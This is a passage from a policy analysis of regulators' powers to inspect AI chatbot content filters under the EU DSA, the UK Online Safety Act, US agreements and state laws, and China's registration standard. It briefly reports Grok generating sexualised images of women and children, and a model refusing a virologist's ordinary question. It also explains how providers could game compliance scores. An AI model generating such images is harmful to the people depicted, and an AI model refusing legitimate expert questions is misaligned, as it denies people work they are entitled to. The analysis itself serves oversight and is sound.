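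The DSA's definition of content moderation covers material that users provide, so it fits a filter on prompts better than one on replies, which the model writes. Reply filters probably still fall within the risk assessment, because providers must also consider any other relevant algorithmic system.

| DSA article | What it provides for | What it could reveal about ChatGPT's filters |
|---|---|---|
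| 34, risk assessment | OpenAI assesses risks every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, and keeps the supporting documents for three years | Which harms the filters should reduce, and the tests behind OpenAI's claims |
| 37, independent audit | An outside auditor, paid by OpenAI, checks compliance every year with access to data and premises | Whether the filters work as the risk assessment says |
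| 40, data access | The Commission or the Irish regulator can demand data and an explanation of how algorithms work and how OpenAI tests them; approved researchers can request data on systemic risks | Thresholds, flag rates, and perhaps errors by language |
| 67, information requests | The Commission questions OpenAI, or others who may know about a suspected breach | Written policies, change history, and what contractors know |
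| 69, inspections | Officials enter premises, copy records and demand explanations of software and data handling | The settings on the servers that handle real traffic |
| 72, monitoring | The Commission orders access to databases and algorithms, has documents preserved, and appoints outside experts | Production logs, and changes over a longer period |

The DSA also allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which is more than Article 101 of the AI Act allows. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

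The EU Digital Services Act's rules on auditors are stricter than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has promised for embedded evaluators as a group. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may be reluctant to lose such a large client.

The extra duties begin four months after notification. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says "by January 2027". The first audit should follow within about a year, so no DSA audit of ChatGPT's filters exists yet.

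Enforcement may take much longer. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026, almost exactly two years after designating it. At the same pace, any fine over ChatGPT would come in August 2028.

Researchers' access has also started slowly. PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that applicants withdrew six of them. A company can also ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. If a researcher wanted to study ChatGPT's filters, OpenAI could reasonably object to releasing classifier scores for individual prompts, but monthly error rates for each language would be much safer to share.

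### What Ofcom can demand

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. It can require a company to hand over information or run a test to produce it. It can also remotely watch a service's algorithms operate, which would let its staff see a filter handle test requests in real time. Ofcom can interview employees, appoint an outside expert to write a report at the company's expense, inspect premises and audit the company. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

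Ofcom could use these powers to learn nearly everything about a filter, but only on services the Act covers and for the harms it regulates, mainly illegal content and content harmful to children. It could examine in detail a filter for child sexual abuse material, but would have little reason to ask why Fable 5 refuses a virologist's question.

Some chatbots were outside the Act altogether in January 2026. Mondaq (2026) explains that it didn't cover a chatbot if all three of these conditions held:

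- Users could interact only with the chatbot and not with each other.
- It didn't search several websites or databases when it answered.
- It couldn't generate pornographic content.

ChatGPT's web search brings it within the Act. It is less clear whether the duties on search services cover replies the model writes without searching. A companion app with no search could fall outside the Act even if users discussed suicide with it every day.

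Under the third condition, if an app's underlying model can write pornography but a filter reliably stops it, the company could argue that the app can't generate pornography and that the Act doesn't apply. Ofcom would need to know how well the filter works to decide whether it has the power to ask for that information.

In February 2026, the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so these boundaries may change. Even then, how a filter treats legal but dangerous advice to adults would remain largely outside Ofcom's remit.

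### The investigations of X over Grok

Grok's sexualised images of women and children prompted investigations under both British and EU law. The British case was easier to bring than one against a standalone chatbot, because the Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user post.

Ofcom opened its investigation of the company behind X on 12 January 2026. According to Mondaq, Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or changed Grok, and whether it took proportionate measures to keep such content from users and remove it quickly. It is also examining age checks and privacy protection. Later that month, Ofcom confirmed that X had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images, but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

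These questions cover both X's current filter and what X did before the harm. Ofcom would need dated records of risk assessments, tests and settings to answer them.

The Commission seems to have had the same concern. In early January, it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It could do this because X had long been a designated platform under the DSA. In March 2024, it had already used its information powers to ask eight large services, including X and Microsoft's Bing, how they managed the risks of generative AI, according to CryptoSlate's *EU launches inquiry into how tech giants are dealing with risks*.

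On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok and X's recommender systems. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them. PPC Land's review of DSA enforcement, published seven months later, lists the opening of the case but no findings. X's €120 million fine of December 2025 was for other breaches, including failures in its advertising archive.

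Both investigations concern X, although the standalone Grok chatbot produced such images too. The AI Act's new ban could cover the chatbot, because it applies to AI systems whether or not they belong to a social network. xAI developed both the chatbot and Grok's model, so the AI Office would be responsible for the chatbot as well.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has produced much of the best public evidence on how well filters withstand attack, but it isn't a regulator. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law entitles it to a company's models, filters or logs, so it gets access only if the company agrees.

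Voluntary cooperation can produce better tests than a legal demand. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, exempted UK AISI's accounts from bans, whereas a company under investigation would have more reason to give short answers through its lawyers. But a company can also refuse UK AISI access, limit it to a few days or exclude a classifier from testing. UK AISI can't fine a company for this, and it can't require a fix when it finds a universal jailbreak. Ofcom could demand records about the same filter if the Online Safety Act covered the service and the weakness concerned illegal content or children.

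## What can authorities in the United States and China demand to see?

No US federal agency is specifically responsible for inspecting content filters, so the federal government learns about them mainly through agreements with the companies. China's national standard specifies how many test questions providers should ask and what scores they should reach, but these scores show less about the filters than they seem to.

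### Access by agreement

The main federal policy is an executive order that President Trump signed a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

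The order doesn't mention filters, and the classified test measures what a model can do, not how well a filter restrains it. The 30 days also come before the release to partners, who may get a version with fewer safeguards, as they did with Mythos 5. A company that plans to release a model to the public months later could therefore complete the process before finishing the filter for the public version.

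The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. The Commerce Department could still impose the Fable 5 export controls ten days later because it relied on other powers.

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August, and that the government was keeping the rules private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to publish them. Officials may well ask for information about safeguards under the framework, but outsiders can't check while its terms are secret.

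CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also works through voluntary agreements, a process the Biden administration set up. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers have agreed to let it test models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Companies rely most heavily on filters for these subjects, but developers can legally decline to sign an agreement.

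An agreement can still give officials more than the order offers. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. This includes access to the models' safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers. Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether a model qualifies.

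Anthropic's promise to share new safeguards covers only those it builds in response to significant jailbreaks or misuse. The biology classifier retrained in August 2026 was meant to let more questions through, so testers might not receive a similar future change before its public release. The promise also doesn't mention thresholds, change logs or production records.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

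- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection systems work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

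A content filter could easily count as a control or a detection system, so the auditor would have grounds to examine it. But under these terms the auditor reports to the board, and the government doesn't automatically receive anything. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves. One company's auditor might spend weeks attacking the filter while another's reads a description of it, and both companies could say they had kept their promise.

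Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, although Microsoft runs its own filter on Azure and Amazon rents out models on Bedrock.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until then, a company that skips its audit faces embarrassment and perhaps difficult questions from customers, but no penalty under the accord.

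### What the Federal Trade Commission can compel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to answer detailed questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. This power comes from section 6(b) of the FTC Act, and the other federal bodies discussed here lack it. A company that refuses can end up in court. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children, which would be hard to answer fully without describing any filters they use for this purpose.

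The FTC can also investigate particular companies for unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. In such an investigation, the FTC can demand internal documents, including a filter's test results and settings, if they are relevant to the suspected offence.

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot blocks sexual conversations with minors, but the filter doesn't run in the phone app. The FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive without any law on AI. Its power over deceptive claims also gives some legal force to voluntary promises, because a company that publicly claims to have passed an audit needs to have had one. This power is much less useful if the company makes no specific claim, or if the danger is to national security rather than to its customers.

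### What the states require

State laws impose duties that the federal government has avoided, but they mostly require companies to write documents.

| Law | Applies from | What the company must produce | Where a filter comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports to the state's emergency office | As one of the measures that reduce catastrophic risks |
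| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | As part of the framework |
| California, SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 | A child-safety risk assessment before the release of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot | As one of the protections the operator may rely on |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate and use outside assessors. The law doesn't require an outside audit, a minimum detection rate or a record of changes to a filter. A developer can remove trade secrets from the published version, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years.

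The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company's framework says that a classifier checks every reply about biological weapons and it checks only half of them, the attorney general may have a case. But someone has to discover the discrepancy first, perhaps an employee, since the law protects certain whistleblowers. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone is hurt usually falls outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, as under the EU AI Act.

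California legislators have also considered who should audit AI. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither text contains a test for content filters.

SB 1119 deals more directly with what users experience. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the law is named after Adam Raine and was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 10 September 2026. Before release, an operator must document foreseeable harms to children, including psychological and emotional harms. It must also record which research and benchmarks it used and what it did about the risks it found. A general-purpose assistant can fall under the law if it sustains a relationship with the user over several conversations. The law exempts tools for customer service, workplace use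 and technical assistance.

Some of its rules are easy to inspect. For example, the chatbot must generally limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, which an inspector could check by timing a test account. Other rules require an inspector to judge a long conversation, such as the rule that the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it emotionally or to hide how much they use it. Brinsa argues that a company can't comply by adding banned phrases to a filter, because the harm may build up over a hundred messages that each look acceptable.

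The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Brinsa suggests that a memory upgrade or a change that makes the chatbot warmer might qualify. A large increase in a filter's threshold could affect children just as much, but a company may regard it as routine maintenance.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some of them. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

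### Registration and testing in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in 2023, require providers to go through a security assessment and register if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under the measures, inspectors can also require providers to explain their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and to supply technical support and data. This power should cover a classifier that blocks users' questions, since it is one of the service's algorithms.

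TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the details of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It tells providers to assess themselves or hire a third party, then submit the report when they register. A self-assessment must be signed by the provider's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance. The signatures make it harder to blame a junior engineer for a false report, but they don't provide an independent check on the company's assessment.

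The successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025 and kept the main numbers. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, although it is meant to support registration, and Chinese regulators and outside testers can also use its methods. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which have to pass the test, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

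The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from terrorism to harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination, twelve concern commercial violations and individual rights, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. For the assessment, a provider needs four collections:

| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|
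| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks |
| Questions that might produce risky content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 20 on each of a list of subjects, including China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender and health |

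The provider must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions that test for risky content at least monthly. The questions must cover every language the service supports, which is more than any of the American rules above require.

### Scoring a service

Suppose a company wants to register a chatbot. It draws random questions from its collections and gets the following results.

| Test | Questions | Required | Result | Outcome |
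|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks | 940 (94%) | Pass |
| Risky content, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 915 (91.5%) | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 287 (95.7%) | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 18 (6%) | Fail |

The chatbot refused three more harmless questions than the standard allows, so it fails the whole assessment of output safety, which requires every result to meet its limit. The limit on refusals is the most useful feature of the Chinese test, because it prevents a provider from passing by blocking everything. None of the American or European rules discussed so far sets a numerical limit on mistaken blocks.

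The other numerical requirements are easier to meet. A chatbot that failed all 50 questions on terrorism and extremism in a collection of 2,000, but answered the rest safely, would still score 97.5% overall.

Chance can also help a provider just below the limit pass. Suppose its model answers 1,780 of the 2,000 questions safely, which is 89%. A random sample of 1,000 would still contain at least 900 safe answers about 9% of the time. If the provider drew ten samples and reported only the best, it would have about a 60% chance of passing that test. An inspector could prevent this by choosing the sample.

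A provider can also train its model on the test questions, because it writes them itself. The 2025 standard suggests using a collection of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require these questions to be kept separate from those in the final assessment. A model trained on its own test questions could score highly and still fail when a user words a question differently.

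### Why the scores say little about the filter

The standard's content tests apply to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's original output before any other processing, so they apparently exclude the effects of an output filter.

Suppose a model gives 880 safe replies to 1,000 questions and its output filter catches 110 of the 120 risky ones. Users would see only 10 risky replies, but the service would fail with a score of 88%. If another model gave 910 safe replies and had no output filter, users would see 90 risky replies, but the service would pass. China's numerical test, like an inspection of the weights alone, therefore doesn't measure the safety of the service that people use. Testing the model without its filter is still useful because the filter can go down.

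Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese services filter replies, but the standard doesn't require a comparison of results with the filter on and off.

Under the standard, assessors check the filter on users' questions mostly by reading technical documents. These must show that the provider uses methods such as keywords and classifiers to detect illegal or "unhealthy" input, as the standard requires. The standard sets no detection rate for this filter, and a keyword list with 10,000 entries meets the size requirement regardless of how many prohibited questions it catches.

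The provider must also announce when it will suspend users who keep entering prohibited text. TC260 had set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each provider choose its own limit. This probably spares some people who trigger a bad classifier by accident, though it leaves inspectors with one fewer fixed number to check.

The standard is stricter about models that run on phones and other devices. These models need a security module that checks their replies with tools such as keyword lists, stores safety logs, and updates the lists when the device is online. The provider must allow the logs to be uploaded or exported. China's rule covers companies that offer a service on a device, and it would be hard to enforce against someone running a downloaded model on their own.

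### After registration

Providers must keep monitoring their service, fix the problems they find and reassess the model after important updates. An assessor can ask for the records of each reassessment. The standard doesn't set a deadline for the authorities to test the service again. Because the duty to reassess refers to updates of the model, a provider could replace a classifier or raise its threshold without clearly triggering that duty.

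According to an introduction to the standard's English translation, its stricter measures may not be enforceable because competition is fierce and Chinese companies often change their models. Authorities can easily verify the weekly keyword updates from dated files. Checking whether every important update to a popular chatbot led to a proper reassessment would take far more work.

### A number or an explanation

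A fixed pass mark lets an inspector reject a service without arguing over what "adequate" means. An official in California who reads a framework under SB 53 has only the company's explanation of why its filter is good enough. The official can punish a false statement, but has no required score to compare with the results. But the company can change its filter as soon as it discovers a new attack, whereas a detailed legal test might encourage it to keep a weaker filter that it knows will pass.

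Which risks the test covers matters more than the pass mark. The Chinese standard combines questions about bombs and questions about the state's reputation in one score. A provider can raise that score by suppressing more criticism of the government, without improving its protection against violence. The earlier TC260 document at least told providers to pay attention to malware and biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage and no separate pass mark for these dangers.

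Even the rule against excessive refusals can serve censorship. A model has to answer most questions about China's political system and history, but it loses points if the answer harms the national image. A stock statement that praises the government satisfies both requirements. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 gave such statements far more often than it refused, although their study doesn't show that the Chinese test was the cause.

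A regulator elsewhere could copy the limit on mistaken refusals without the list of prohibited opinions. It would need to write its own questions, keep them secret from the provider and report each kind of harm separately. It would also have to test the service with the filter running. The Chinese standard doesn't require this, and American officials can mostly do it only if the company agrees.
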